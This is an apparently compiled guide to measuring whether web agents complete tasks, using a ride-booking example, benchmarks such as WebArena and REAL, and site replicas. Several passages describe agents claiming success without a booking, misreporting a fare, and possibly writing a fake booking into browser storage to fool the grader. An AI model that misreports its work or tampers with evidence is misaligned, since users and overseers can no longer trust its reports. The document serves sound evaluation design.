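# How to measure whether a web agent completed a task such as booking a ride

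## What has to be measured when an agent books a ride

A web agent is an AI model, with the software around it, that operates a web browser on a person's behalf. It reads pages, clicks and types to carry out a request, such as buying a pair of shoes or booking a car. To measure how well an agent does this, developers give it a request on a website and score the result. The score is useful only if it separates attempts that did what the person asked from those that did not.

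Ride booking is a common demonstration for agents. OpenAI named Uber as a partner when it introduced its Operator agent, and Google first opened its multi-step Android agent to food delivery, grocery and ride-hailing apps, according to *AI 打车，拿到“大结果”了吗？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. But *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that outside agents booked only four Uber rides in one week. We can't calculate a success rate from that count because, as 爱范儿 points out, Uber did not publish how many requests people made or how many stalled midway. A test records how many tasks the agent attempted and has a known correct result for each.

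For example, a user might ask an agent, "Book the cheapest car that seats five from 100 Market Street to San Francisco Airport for 8:30 tomorrow morning, and tell me the fare." The site offers X (4 seats, $38), Comfort (4 seats, $46), XL (6 seats, $57) and Black SUV (6 seats, $98). The agent should book one XL and tell the user that the fare is $57.

### One attempt, step by step

Suppose the test runs on a replica, a working copy of a well-known website with fixed data and no real-world effects, so no driver comes. The agent receives the request and a view of the starting page. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a test built on working websites that researchers host themselves, lets the agent's developer choose among three kinds of view. A screenshot gives the page as pixels. The Document Object Model (DOM) gives the page's code as a tree of elements. The accessibility tree keeps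 only the elements that matter for displaying the content, and lists each one's role (such as link or button), text and properties. One reason to prefer the accessibility tree is that it is shorter than the DOM. The real web pages in *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) have an average of 1,135 elements each.

The view also affects how the agent specifies an action. With an accessibility tree, the XL option might appear as element 214, a button with the text "XL, 6 seats, $57", and the agent replies with an instruction to click element 214. With only a screenshot, the agent has to specify a point on the screen to click.

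The agent types the pickup address, picks the matching suggestion and does the same for the airport. Next it opens the scheduling menu to set tomorrow's date and 8:30. Agents can get stuck in this menu. *REAL* (Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues, 2025), which tests agents on copies of websites, including a ride-hailing one, describes agents that entered the scheduling menu and failed to find a way back out. If the scheduling works, the agent compares the four cars, selects XL, presses the request button, reads the confirmation page, and writes a final message with the fare.

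The environment is the website, together with the browser and the data behind it. An evaluation harness is the program that sets up the website, gives the agent the task, records what it does, stops it and calls the scoring code. An attempt is one run from the starting page to the stop, and its trajectory is the record of the screenshots or page contents, the actions and the final message. An attempt normally stops when the agent gives a completion signal, declaring that it has finished, or reaches a step limit. The harness then assigns a reward. An outcome reward, usually 0 or 1, depends on whether the agent achieved the requested result. A process reward, usually between 0 and 1, measures how well the agent carried out the steps, whatever the result.

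An agent's completion signal is not evidence that it did the task. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, illustrates this in its engineering guidance with a flight-booking agent. The agent may end by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the site's database contains a reservation.

### The formal version

Researchers model this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the agent's action. "Partially observable" means the agent sees only part of the situation.

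At step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, which covers everything the site and browser hold, including the stored bookings. The agent receives an observation $o_t$, the page in one of the forms above, and chooses an action $a_t$ based on the request, the observation and what has happened so far. The action moves the environment to a new state $s_{t+1}$. On a replica with fixed data, the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. At the last step $T$ the scoring code assigns a reward $r$. Garg and colleagues use a reward of either 0 or 1, while *WebShop*, a simulated online shop by Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), allows any value from 0 to 1. Zhou and colleagues compute the reward from the whole sequence of actions and states, so it can also depend on what happened before the last step.

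Most of the difficulty in judging an attempt comes from the difference between what the site has stored, $s$, and what the page shows, $o$. Two attempts can end on identical pages, with the same $o_T$, even though the site has stored different bookings in $s_T$. If only one of those bookings is correct, no judge that looks only at the final page can score both attempts correctly.

### Five ways the attempt can end

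| Ending | Final message | Final screenshot | Stored record | Right score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct booking | "I booked an XL. The fare is $57." | Confirmation: XL, $57 | One XL at 8:30, $57 | 1 |
| Wrong car | "I booked a Comfort. The fare is $46." | Confirmation: Comfort, $46 | One Comfort at 8:30, $46 | 0 |
| Correct car, booked twice | "I booked an XL. The fare is $57." | Confirmation: XL, $57 | Two XLs at 8:30, $57 each | 0 |
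| No confirmation, success claimed | "I booked an XL. The fare is $57." | Review page, request button still showing | No booking | 0 |
| Correct booking, wrong fare reported | "I booked an XL. The fare is $46." | Confirmation: XL, $57 | One XL at 8:30, $57 | 0 |

All three kinds of evidence contain signs of the wrong car, but a judge can use them only with the information that Comfort seats four, which a confirmation page may not show. If the agent had written "I booked the cheapest suitable car", its message would not have contained any sign of the mistake.

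An agent can make a double booking if the site responds slowly and it presses the button again. The message and the last screenshot are then identical to those of a correct booking, and the duplicate appears only in the stored record. The scoring code must count the bookings in that record, because a check for whether an XL booking for 8:30 exists would still pass. Salesforce, describing its own benchmark for business agents, includes a question that catches this error, which is whether anything else changed that should not have.

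When the agent stops on the review page, its message is false and the record is empty. The screenshot shows the failure, but a careless judge could mistake the page for a confirmation because it lists an XL, a time and a fare. Garg and colleagues describe a similar failure by an agent that had to put two items in a shopping cart. It added one, failed to add the other and checked out as if it had both.

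When the agent books the right ride but misreports the fare, the stored record is correct. A check of the record alone would award full marks, even though the passenger now wrongly expects to pay $46. The request was to book the ride and report the fare, so the score has to check both the booking and the answer. In *REAL*, tasks that combine an action with a question earn a reward of 1 only if both the action and the answer are right.

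For these five endings, a tester can score every attempt correctly using the stored record and the final message together, but not using either alone. The screenshot adds nothing here, but it becomes much more valuable when the tester has no access to the site's records.

### False positives, false negatives and broken tasks

A false positive is a failed attempt that the test scores as a success. A judge that takes the final message as true would pass the double booking and the missing booking, and probably the other two failures, so it would report five successes out of five when only one attempt succeeded. Checking the record for an XL at 8:30 removes two of those errors, the wrong car and the missing booking.

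A false negative is a successful attempt that the test scores as a failure. Suppose the agent makes the correct booking and reports the fare as "$57.00", but the answer on file is "$57". The attempt fails under Zhou and colleagues' strictest matching rule, which accepts only an identical answer. They also provide a rule that accepts any answer containing the expected text, and another that uses a language model to judge whether the two answers mean the same thing. Looser rules can accept wrong answers. For example, if the expected text is "57", the containment rule accepts "The fare is $157".

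A broken task is one that no agent could pass because the instructions, the data or the site is faulty. For example, if the replica mistakenly has no XL available at 8:30 but the scoring code requires one, every agent fails. This differs from a task that is impossible on purpose. Zhou and colleagues ask for the phone number of a shop whose site does not list one, and the correct response is to report that it cannot be found. A ride test could do the same by removing both six-seat cars, as long as its scoring code accepts "no car seats five" as the right answer.

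### Where a score goes wrong

A wrong verdict can come from the scoring code or from another part of the evaluation. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited attempts that public benchmarks had marked as failures. They treat a score as the output of a pipeline with four stages: task construction, trajectory observation, scoring and reporting.

A ride request that says "tomorrow" can fail at task construction. If the replica's calendar is fixed at a date in 2024 and the agent works from today's date, the agent and the scoring code will use different dates for the ride. Evidence can then be lost at the recording stage. If a harness saves only final messages, nobody can later tell a correct booking from a double booking or a missing one. Dong and colleagues found that withholding screenshots from model judges changed some of their verdicts.

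Their rule for scoring is that the code should test exactly what the task states. Code that tests less accepts the second XL, while code that tests more can reject a good booking, for example because the agent picked the airport from a list instead of typing "SFO".

A success rate can mislead even when every attempt is scored correctly. An agent that succeeds in 60 of 100 attempts scores 60% whether it booked the wrong car in the other 40 or the site was down. A double booking and a missing booking also both score 0, although the first costs the passenger an extra $57 and the second may make them miss a flight.

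### History: tests from 2017 to 2023

The early tests now matter mainly for their methods of determining whether a task was done, because their scores come from models that current ones surpassed long ago.

*World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) had agents use websites through low-level keyboard and mouse actions, and saved the sites' network traffic so that a test could replay it offline. It also introduced MiniWoB, a set of small artificial pages. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) extended this set to MiniWoB++, with longer tasks and varying layouts. Most tasks gave a single reward of +1 or −1 at the end. Agents that had first learned by imitating people tended to press "Submit" before ticking all the required boxes. The researchers thought this was probably because every demonstration included that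 click, while the other clicks varied.

Liu and colleagues also adapted the flight-search form of Alaska Airlines, replacing the server with a stand-in and freezing the date at 1 March 2017. The agent's score was the fraction of fields it filled in correctly, provided it filled in all the required ones. On the harder version, it averaged 0.86. That average is hard to interpret as a success rate, because a form with the wrong departure day still gets most of the credit.

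MiniWoB++ includes a flight-booking task similar to the ride request. *Synapse* (2023) describes it as searching for a flight and then booking one that meets a condition. *A Real-World WebAgent with Planning, Long Context Understanding, and Program Synthesis* (Gur, Furuta et al., 2023) reports a success rate of 0.99 on this task, but the same model reached only 0.16 on a separate task of choosing a date.

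*WebShop* offered a single simulated shop with 1.18 million real products. The attempt ended when the agent pressed "Buy", so a double purchase could not occur. The reward was

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{\text{matching attributes} + \text{matching options} + \text{price within limit}}{\text{requested attributes} + \text{requested options} + 1}$$

where the price term is 1 or 0 and $r_{\text{type}}$ is low if the agent bought an obviously different kind of product. Applied to the ride, with five seats as the attribute, 8:30 as the option and a price limit of $60, the Comfort would earn two thirds. Yao and colleagues therefore reported the share of perfect scores separately, and the two figures were far apart. Their best agent averaged 62.4 points out of 100 but fully satisfied only 28.7% of instructions, against 59.6% for human experts.

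*Mind2Web* used saved snapshots of 137 real websites, with 2,350 tasks. It compared the agent's steps with those a person had recorded, and a task passed only if every step matched. On websites it had seen in training, one model got 52.0% of steps right but passed 5.2% of tasks. An agent that set the pickup time before the destination could fail this test even if its steps would have booked the right ride. Deng and colleagues acknowledged that such false negatives could occur, since many tasks have more than one valid path.

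*WebArena* scored outcomes instead of comparing steps. Its 812 tasks ran on working sites that the researchers hosted and could reset. For tasks that changed something on a site, the scoring code checked the result, such as whether an order existed. The best agent, which used GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks. Computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample, and half of their failures came from misreading the request (for example, giving a travel distance instead of a travel time) or completing only part of it. The sites were a shop, a forum, a code-hosting service and a content management system, plus a map and some reference works, and none of them sold rides.

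## Choosing and building the website the agent acts on

A tester who wants to use the ride request needs a site outside WebArena. The tester can install open-source software, use a replica of a commercial site such as Uber, or run the agent on a live public website with real accounts, prices and consequences. These options differ in realism, repeatability, safety and cost, and in whether the tester can read the site's stored data.

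### Open-source sites that the tester hosts

Zhou and colleagues chose the kinds of site to include in WebArena by going through about 200 examples from their own browser histories and picking the four most prominent categories. For each category, they installed open-source software of the sort that many public sites run on and filled it with data sampled from real sites. Their code-hosting site, for example, is a version of GitLab that contains both popular projects with many open issues and small personal projects. They also created users with different permissions and histories.

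The sites come as Docker containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Scripts reset each site to the same starting state. Whoever hosts the sites also has their source code and administrator access, so the scoring code can query a site's database directly, for example to count the bookings under a passenger's account. *SkillWeaver* (2025), a method for web agents to teach themselves reusable skills, used the source code and administrator access in its experiments.

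Hosting copies of websites takes a lot of storage. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on several versions of the same site, reports that WebArena's copy of Wikipedia needs 89 GB. It estimates that six versions would need about half a terabyte, so it uses sites built for the benchmark instead. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, a later edition of WebArena, scores attempts from saved network traffic, so a tester can at least rescore old attempts without starting the sites again.

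The bigger problem for the ride request is that a tester can install GitLab's software but not Uber's. Testing the agent on another booking application would show whether it can compare cars and fill in a form, but would give little evidence of whether it can use Uber's scheduling menu.

### Live websites

A live website is the most realistic place to test an agent, but it changes between attempts and may block the agent. A blocked attempt doesn't show whether the agent can book a ride. *WebHarbor* (2026), a collection of 153 replica websites, reports how often these problems affected two benchmarks that use live sites. Bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, and site changes had made 22% of the tasks in WebVoyager out of date.

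Repeating a task many times makes blocking more likely. *Silicon Valley builds Amazon and Gmail copycats to train AI agents* (The Star, 2025, reprinted from The New York Times) reports that training requires thousands of agents exploring a site at the same time. It quotes Div Garg, whose company AGI built the REAL replicas: "If you do that on a real website, you will get blocked."

The attempts also have real effects. If an agent correctly books the XL 100 times at $57, the tester has ordered $5,700 of rides. The tester could cancel them, but drivers may already have accepted some. A harness can instead stop each attempt just before the final request, but then there is no booking to check.

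Garg and colleagues point out that testers can't configure a production website to produce the rare situations they want to study, such as an item being out of stock. Testers also can't read Uber's database, so they see only what the passenger's account shows. A list of upcoming trips would reveal a double booking if the harness opened it after the attempt.

### Replicas

A replica avoids the charges and the blocking, and its builder decides what it stores and who can read it. But someone has to build it, and SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* puts the usual price at about $20,000 per website. It also reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them to develop its ChatGPT agent. More than 35 companies now sell training environments of various kinds. Public collections such as REAL and *WebHarbor* are free.

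A replica's realism depends on how much of the original site the builder copied. In *Introducing REAL Bench*, Garg calls the benchmark's sites "near-exact replicas", but according to the disclaimer in the REAL paper, they do not represent the full functionality or appearance of the originals. The disclaimer is the safer guide, since nobody outside Uber could copy it completely.

| | Open-source site | Replica | Live website |
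|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Real software, but not the site the user has in mind | Close to the original on the pages the builder copied | Complete |
| Repeatability | Scripts restore the same starting state | Fixed data and dates, with a quick reset | Prices, pages and availability change |
| Safety | No real purchases | No real purchases | Real charges and real drivers |
| Cost | Storage, servers and setup | Nothing for a public replica, about $20,000 for a commissioned one | Fares, accounts and blocked attempts |
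| Access to stored data | Full | Full, if the builder provides it | Only what the account pages show |

For a task that ends in a purchase, a replica of the website is usually the best place to start. The tester can let the agent press the final button, look at the resulting record and repeat the same test the next day.

### Deciding what to copy

*WebHarbor* treats rebuilding a whole commercial site as impractical and starts from the tasks instead. Each task specifies the pages where the agent starts and finishes, the items and details it must be able to see, the actions it must take and the changes the site must store. Coding agents write a site that meets these requirements, and people check it.

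For the ride request, the starting page needs boxes for the pickup and destination, and the final page is the confirmation. The agent must be able to enter addresses, choose a date and time, see each car's seats and fare, select a car and request it. The site must store each booking with its car, time, route and fare.

A site with only those features could still be too easy. If it listed only the XL, an agent that never read the number of seats would pass. *WebHarbor* therefore includes plausible alternatives and near misses. In the ride example, these are the other three cars. The scheduling menu should also offer 8:30 in the evening, and the address box should suggest more than one Market Street.

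Someone then has to carry out every task by hand on the finished site. In the *WebHarbor* pilot study of 26 websites, 14 had broken or shallow interactions, such as buttons that did nothing. If the button for requesting a ride did nothing, an agent couldn't complete the task. Each *WebHarbor* site went through two or three rounds of review on average, and each round took one to two hours.

### How REAL's sites work

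Udriver, which copies Uber, is one of the 11 sites in REAL. An agent can enter a pickup and a destination, view the route and fare estimates, and request a particular type of ride. The other sites imitate Airbnb, Amazon, DoorDash, Google Calendar, Gmail, OpenTable, LinkedIn, United Airlines, Upwork and Zillow.

Garg and colleagues built the sites with React and Next.js, two widely used tools for making interactive web pages. The pages change as the user acts, so the list of cars, for example, might not exist in the page's code until the agent has entered both addresses. This makes the sites, like many modern commercial ones, harder for agents that rely on extracting text from a page's code. The buttons and menus are based on Material UI, a ready-made library, so a date picker may behave differently from Uber's.

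The sites run on Vercel, a public hosting service, so a tester can open them in a browser without installing anything but depends on the host. The Docker images for REAL were not public when *TimeWarp* considered modifying existing benchmarks, so a tester who finds a fault in Udriver's scheduling menu may have to wait for AGI to repair it.

REAL's tasks also come in two versions, and AGI, Inc.'s *AGI SDK*, the toolkit for running REAL, uses the older one by default. Two scores reported on "REAL" may therefore come from different tasks, so a report should name the version.

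To make the sites deterministic, or fully repeatable, Garg and colleagues fixed the prices, availability and messages, and locked the date pickers and time zones. They also removed CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to block bots) and other bot detection. The user is already logged in when the attempt starts.

### Where Udriver keeps a booking

Uber stores bookings on its servers, whereas Udriver keeps its state in localStorage, a small store that the browser sets aside for each website. The data survives when the agent refreshes the page, moves to another page or opens a second tab, so the agent can still find a booking it made earlier.

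This arrangement makes it easy to run many attempts at once. The harness opens a separate browser for each task, and each browser stores its own site data, so one agent's booking can't appear in another agent's account. On a site with a shared database, the tester would need a separate account or copy of the site for each attempt.

When a website stores its bookings in the browser, an agent may be able to alter the evidence of whether it completed the task. REAL lets agents control the browser in two ways. The higher-level one covers the things a person does, such as clicking and typing. The lower-level one uses the Chrome DevTools Protocol, an interface for programmers, and lets an agent run arbitrary code within the page. An agent with that access could write a booking for an XL ride into localStorage, where the browser keeps the site's data, without using the booking form. A tester who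 wants to know whether an agent can operate a ride-booking site should restrict it to the actions available to a passenger.

### The four control addresses

Each REAL site has four special addresses through which the harness or the tester controls an attempt.

The harness first opens `/config`, with the settings for the attempt added to the end of the address. For example, `/config?location_preset=2&error_booking_ride=true` would load Udriver with New York data and make the booking fail. The address also includes task and run numbers, which link the results to the right task and run. The harness then hands control to the agent.

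During the attempt, `/finish` shows the difference between the site's starting state and its current state. Despite the name, opening it does not end the attempt. A tester developing a task can book the XL by hand and open `/finish` to see what a correct booking adds to the record. The tester can then book a second XL to see how a duplicate appears.

Opening `/submit` ends an attempt that counts towards the public leaderboard. It captures the final state and the agent's written answer, which is included in the URL. The scoring code then calculates the reward, and the site records it under the run's number. In a private test, the agent doesn't need to open `/submit` because the harness can collect the answer when the agent stops.

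`/clear` resets the site's localStorage to its default. If the tester reuses a browser without this reset, an XL ride booked in an earlier attempt will still be there when the next one begins. An agent that books nothing could then pass a check that only looks for an XL booking.

`/config` and `/clear` are on the same website that the agent is using, and a standard action in AGI's toolkit lets the agent open any address. The tester should therefore block the agent from both addresses once the attempt has started. Otherwise, an agent that opened `/clear` after booking would delete its correct result.

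### Settings that change the test

Two of REAL's settings affect how the agent experiences all 11 sites. One simulates a slow network, with a default delay of 2,000 milliseconds in the first version of the paper. The other hides ARIA labels, descriptions in a page's code that help screen readers and feed the accessibility tree. An agent that reads the tree might then find a button without any description, while one that works from screenshots would see no change.

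Garg and colleagues use Udriver to illustrate the settings that are specific to one site.

| Udriver setting | Effect | What a tester can study with the ride request |
|---|---|---|
| `error_finding_driver` | The search for a driver fails | Whether the agent tells the user that it found no driver, or claims success |
| `error_booking_ride` | The booking fails | Whether the agent notices, tries again and avoids a duplicate |
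| `simulating_searching_driver_delay` | The driver search takes longer | Whether the agent waits or gives up |
| `simulating_booking_trip` | The booking step takes longer | Whether the agent presses the request button twice |
| `udriverx_multiplier` | The price calculation for the basic car changes | Whether the agent reads the current prices |
| `comfort_discount` | A discount on Comfort becomes available or changes | Whether a cheaper car with four seats tempts the agent |
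| `location_preset` | Data for a particular city loads | Whether the agent copes with different addresses |

The first version of the paper describes the search delay as a length of time that the tester adjusts, but the later version sets it to "true". A tester should time a search with the setting on and off before relying on it.

The two price settings are especially convenient for the ride request because they don't change the correct answer. If the multiplier raises the X from $38 to $76, or a discount lowers the Comfort from $46 to $30, both cars still seat only four, so the agent should still book the XL for $57. The tester can change the prices between attempts and keep the same scoring code. If the request were for the cheapest car, either change could alter the correct answer and require a change to the scoring code.

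The city preset needs more care because a replica loaded with New York data may not include 100 Market Street or San Francisco Airport. The task would then be broken, unless the tester meant it to be impossible.

Settings like these are a reason to prefer a replica even when cost and safety don't matter. A tester could use the live site for months without seeing a booking fail at the last step, but with Udriver the tester can make every attempt fail there and compare how different agents respond.

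### What the simplifications gain and remove

Every part of Uber that a replica holds constant or leaves out makes attempts easier to repeat, but also removes something a real passenger may have to deal with. A replica can be compared with Uber's own test system for developers, which shows which events Uber expects developers to prepare for and which ones even Uber leaves out of its tests. That system accepts ride requests from programs, so it can't be used to test whether an agent can use the website.

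**Surge pricing.** If prices are fixed, the XL costs $57 in every attempt, and the scoring code can require exactly that fare. On the real site, the fare may rise with demand while the agent is entering the time. An agent that reads $57 in the list, books at $71 and reports $57 has misinformed the passenger. This mistake can't happen if the fare stays the same throughout the attempt. Uber's test system lets developers choose a surge multiplier for each type of car. Udriver also has a multiplier, but the harness sets it at the start, so the fare still doesn't change during the attempt. To test for this mistake, a replica would have to change the fare between the list and the confirmation page.

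**Driver availability and cancellation.** With fixed availability, an agent can't fail just because no XL was free. The error settings can still make a search or a booking fail. None of the Udriver settings that Garg and colleagues describe makes a driver accept a ride and then cancel it. Uber's test system has a command for changing a driver's state during a simulated trip, and someone building a replica could add a similar one. But for a ride at 8:30 tomorrow, a cancellation would probably come long after the agent had stopped. Testing the agent's response would require a longer task in which it has to check the booking again in the morning.

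**Dates and times.** If the site's calendar is fixed to one date, "tomorrow" is the same day in every attempt, and the scoring code can check for one exact date. Fixing the date also removes some awkward cases. An agent that starts at 11:58 at night might choose the date after midnight, when "tomorrow" is a day later. A user in New York who books a car in San Francisco for 8:30 could mean either time zone, though the pickup address suggests San Francisco time.

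**Logging in.** Because the user is already logged in, the tester doesn't have to give the agent a password, and every attempt starts from the same account. But the test then leaves out the login page, any code sent to the passenger's phone, and the chance of the site logging the agent out halfway through. Replicas can include some of this, as in *WebHarbor*, where nearly a third of the tasks require the agent to log in.

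**Bot detection.** If the test site has no CAPTCHAs, a larger share of the failures comes from how the agent handles the booking. But the tester can't see whether the agent would respond to a CAPTCHA by asking the user for help, giving up, or trying to get around it, which a company would want to know before releasing the agent.

**Payment approval.** No booking on Udriver charges a card, so an agent can repeat a mistake there without costing anyone money. REAL includes tasks with invalid payment details, which test whether an agent reports a refusal. A real payment can fail in other ways. For example, the bank may ask the passenger to approve the charge on a phone, and the agent then has to wait or explain why the ride is not yet booked. Uber's test system is no substitute for real payments because, unlike the real service, it accepts requests from users who have no payment details on file.

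A ride-booking site can ask for the user's location, which prompts the browser to ask the user for permission. A replica that loads a preset city can skip this step and keep the pickup point the same wherever the browser runs. If the browser runs in a distant data centre, a live site might suggest a pickup near there. The ride request gives a full pickup address, so a careful agent would replace the suggestion, but a request to "get me a car from here" would depend entirely on the suggested location.

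Uber restricts pickups in some places, but its test system lets those requests through. If a replica also accepts every address, an agent never has to find another pickup point nearby. Maps are also difficult to copy. *WebHarbor* approximates interactive maps or replaces them with static substitutes, so an agent may have no pin to drag to the correct side of Market Street.

A tester can put some of these difficulties back one at a time, preferably after confirming that a correct booking passes on the plain version. If an agent later fails with the booking error switched on, the tester knows that the ordinary task works and can look at how the agent handled the error.

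### Legal questions about copying websites

Udriver imitates another company's website. Garg and colleagues defend their replicas as fair use, the doctrine in US law that permits some copying without the owner's permission. In the conference version of their paper, they argue that the work serves academic and non-commercial research, transforms the original by making it deterministic, uses only the interface elements the research needs, and does not compete with the original site. They add that all the data is synthetic and that the companies have not endorsed the replicas.

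The first of those grounds, non-commercial use, is debatable. AGI has raised $10 million from investors, and according to The Star, AI companies pay start-ups such as AGI to build replicas for training. Some start-ups also put their replicas online to advertise to those customers. A university that builds a ride-booking site for a single experiment would have a stronger claim to be non-commercial.

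According to the same report, in the summer of 2025 lawyers for United Airlines noticed a copy of the airline's website that used the United name and logo, and sent AGI a takedown notice alleging copyright infringement. Garg removed the logo and changed the name to "Fly Unified". The REAL paper had already listed the site as FlyUnified in April, so the dispute was presumably about the branding on the pages.

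The other replicas also have altered names, such as Udriver for Uber and Omnizon for Amazon. Garg told the newspaper that he was not worried about further legal action now that the names and logos were gone. But a new name doesn't settle whether someone may copy the design. *WebHarbor* acknowledges that third parties may hold rights in website designs, images and trademarks. It uses some images from the original sites and tells anyone who reuses them to respect the licences.

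Robin Feldman, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, said that using such copies to train AI could infringe the owners' copyright, but that courts may eventually rule it legal. John Qian, whose start-up Matrices also builds replicas, agreed that the law was not completely settled. A tester who builds a ride-booking site can reduce the risk by using an invented brand, original images and synthetic data, and by keeping the site private.

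Using the live site instead can also lead to a dispute. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a product meant to automate shopping on Amazon's website.

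## Writing the task and running the attempt

Before writing the task, the tester has to decide what counts as a booking. A ride's status keeps changing after the passenger requests it, so a harness may get a different result if it checks the record the next morning instead of in the afternoon.

### What "booked" means

Uber lets businesses order rides for their guests through software, and its *Get Guest Trip* documentation lists the statuses a trip can have. An immediate ride starts as `processing` while Uber looks for a driver, and a ride for later is `scheduled` until it has one. The ride becomes `accepted` when a driver takes it, `arriving` when the driver is near the pickup point, `in_progress` once the passenger is in the car and `completed` after the drop-off.

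A trip can also end as `no_drivers_available`, `rider_canceled` or `driver_canceled`. According to Uber's *Status Change Notification*, though, if a driver cancels on the way to the pickup, Uber looks for another driver and changes the status to `driver_redispatched`. The trip ends as `driver_canceled` only if the driver cancels after waiting at the pickup point.

Suppose an agent correctly requests the XL at three in the afternoon for 8:30 the next morning, then stops. When Uber assigns a driver in advance, it usually does so between about four hours and 30 minutes before the pickup, here between 4:30 and 8:00 a.m. Whether the agent passes depends on which stage the tester requires the booking to reach.

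| What happens to the XL request | "Booked" means the site holds an active request when the attempt ends | "Booked" means a driver accepted | "Booked" means the passenger arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver completes the trip | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The driver waits at the pickup, then cancels | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No driver is available | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent cancels its own booking before stopping | 0 | 0 | 0 |

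The agent did the same thing in the first three rows. A tester who requires an arrival is therefore measuring the drivers' behavior as well as the agent's, and has to wait until the next morning for a result. For this task, "booked" should mean that when the attempt ends, the site holds exactly one active request, for the right car, route and time. Requiring an active request excludes the last row, where the record still contains an XL request but its status is `rider_canceled`.

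A request for an immediate ride needs a different definition of completion. The user would expect the agent to wait until a driver accepts, and to tell them if none does. Uber's *Frequently Asked Questions* suggests that businesses flag a request that has gone more than five minutes without a driver, and an agent could reasonably warn its user after the same wait.

The choice of end state also affects which fare the agent should report. According to Uber's documentation, the final price field stays empty until the trip ends, and the example there of a trip that the driver cancelled has a price of $6.00. An agent that stops after booking can report only the quoted fare, so the correct answer is $57 whatever the passenger eventually pays.

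Developers can rehearse a whole trip in Uber's test system. Uber's *Guest Rides Sandbox Overview* describes how a program creates mock riders and drivers, requests a trip and then sends the driver the commands `ACCEPT`, `ARRIVED`, `BEGIN_TRIP` and `DROPOFF`. Uber's *Update Sandbox Run Driver State* adds that the commands must follow this order. If the program sends `CANCEL` after `ACCEPT`, another driver comes unless the first has already been at the pickup for five minutes.

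Uber's test system is meant for programs, not web agents, and is poorly suited even to a trial run of the ride request. Its mock drivers disappear after eight hours, so drivers created at three in the afternoon would be gone by 8:30 the next morning. Uber also calls the system "temperamental".

### The task file

With that definition settled, the tester can write down everything the harness needs. An illustrative file for the ride request might look like this:

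```
task:             ride-xl-01, version 1
goal:             Book the cheapest car that seats five from
                  100 Market Street to San Francisco Airport for
                  8:30 tomorrow morning, and tell me the fare.
start:            home page of the ride site, user logged in
settings:         San Francisco data, normal prices, no errors
site date:        Tuesday 3 March 2026, 15:00, San Francisco time
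user data:        one passenger, one saved card, no upcoming trips
expected record:  exactly one active booking
                    car: XL        fare: $57
                    pickup: 100 Market Street, 4 March 2026, 08:30
                    destination: San Francisco Airport
expected answer:  $57
step limit:       40
time limit:       10 minutes
possible:         true
```

The harness gives the agent the goal and, to fix the meaning of "tomorrow", the site's date, but not the expected record or answer.

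If nothing goes wrong, the task takes about 13 actions: three for each address, four for the schedule, two to select and request the XL, and one to report the fare. REAL's toolkit from AGI, Inc. allows 25 steps by default, which leaves 12 for making and correcting mistakes. A limit of 40 gives the agent more steps to recover if it gets stuck in the scheduling menu.

The time limit can make the step limit irrelevant. In each step, the agent calls the model and loads a page. *WebFovea* (2026), a paper on an agent that works from screenshots, reports that attempts often ran out of time before reaching the step limit, and that raising one limit without the other had little effect. In the ride task, ten minutes is enough for 40 steps only if each takes 15 seconds or less. A model that needs 20 seconds per step can take only 30 steps.

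### Three ambiguous wordings

A good way to check the goal is to ask two people to carry it out separately and compare the bookings. Each of these wordings could lead them to make different bookings.

| Wording | Two reasonable results | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "Find a car to the airport for five of us." | The agent reports the XL and its fare, or books it | "Book a car…", or "Tell me which car to take, but don't book it." |
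| "Get us to the airport for 8:30." | Pickup at 8:30, or arrival by 8:30 | "Pick us up at 8:30." |
| "Book a nice big car for five." | The XL at $57, or the Black SUV at $98 | "Book the cheapest car that seats five." |

The first wording is the most troublesome because, under one reading, the agent spends the user's money. The tester could keep the other two wordings and accept either result, but the test would no longer show whether the agent can follow a specific time or compare prices.

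Even revised tests still have these faults. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) used the corrected wordings from *WebArena-Verified* and still set aside 42 of 623 tasks as ambiguous, underspecified or impossible to complete reliably. The expected answers need checking too. *Surfer 2* (2025), which describes another agent, changed one WebArena answer from 24 orders to 21, so an agent that had counted correctly would have failed the original task.

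Real users write vague requests, and if a tester clarifies every goal, the test won't show how an agent handles them. To measure this, the tester can keep "Get us to the airport for 8:30" as a separate task in which the correct response is to ask which time the user means.

### Impossible tasks

If every task in a test is possible, an agent never loses points for being unable to admit failure. Garg and colleagues therefore mark some REAL tasks `possible: false`, such as booking a flight that doesn't exist. Users make such requests without knowing they are impossible. To make the ride task impossible, the tester has to remove both six-seat cars, because removing only the XL would make the $98 Black SUV the correct answer.

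*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes a systematic way to build these tasks for agents that use a fixed set of software tools. The researchers ran several agents on a task that could be completed, found the tools that every successful attempt had used, and removed them. This method relies on the agents finding every way to complete the task. If they all chose the XL, the tester might overlook the Black SUV.

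An agent needs a way to refuse, and REAL's toolkit provides an action called `report_infeasible`, which takes a reason. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) counts a refusal as correct only if the agent identifies what blocks the task, doesn't invent a result, formally abandons the task and gives the true reason. On 64 blocked tasks in a computer terminal, an agent identified the blocker in 54 but met all the requirements in only 26. A judge that checked only whether the agent noticed the blocker would have more than doubled the agent's score.

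In the ride task, an agent refuses correctly if it leaves no booking on the account and tells the user that no available car seats five. An agent that blames a declined card has refused for the wrong reason. An agent that books two X cars for $76 has found enough seats but made a purchase the user didn't ask for, so it should score 0.

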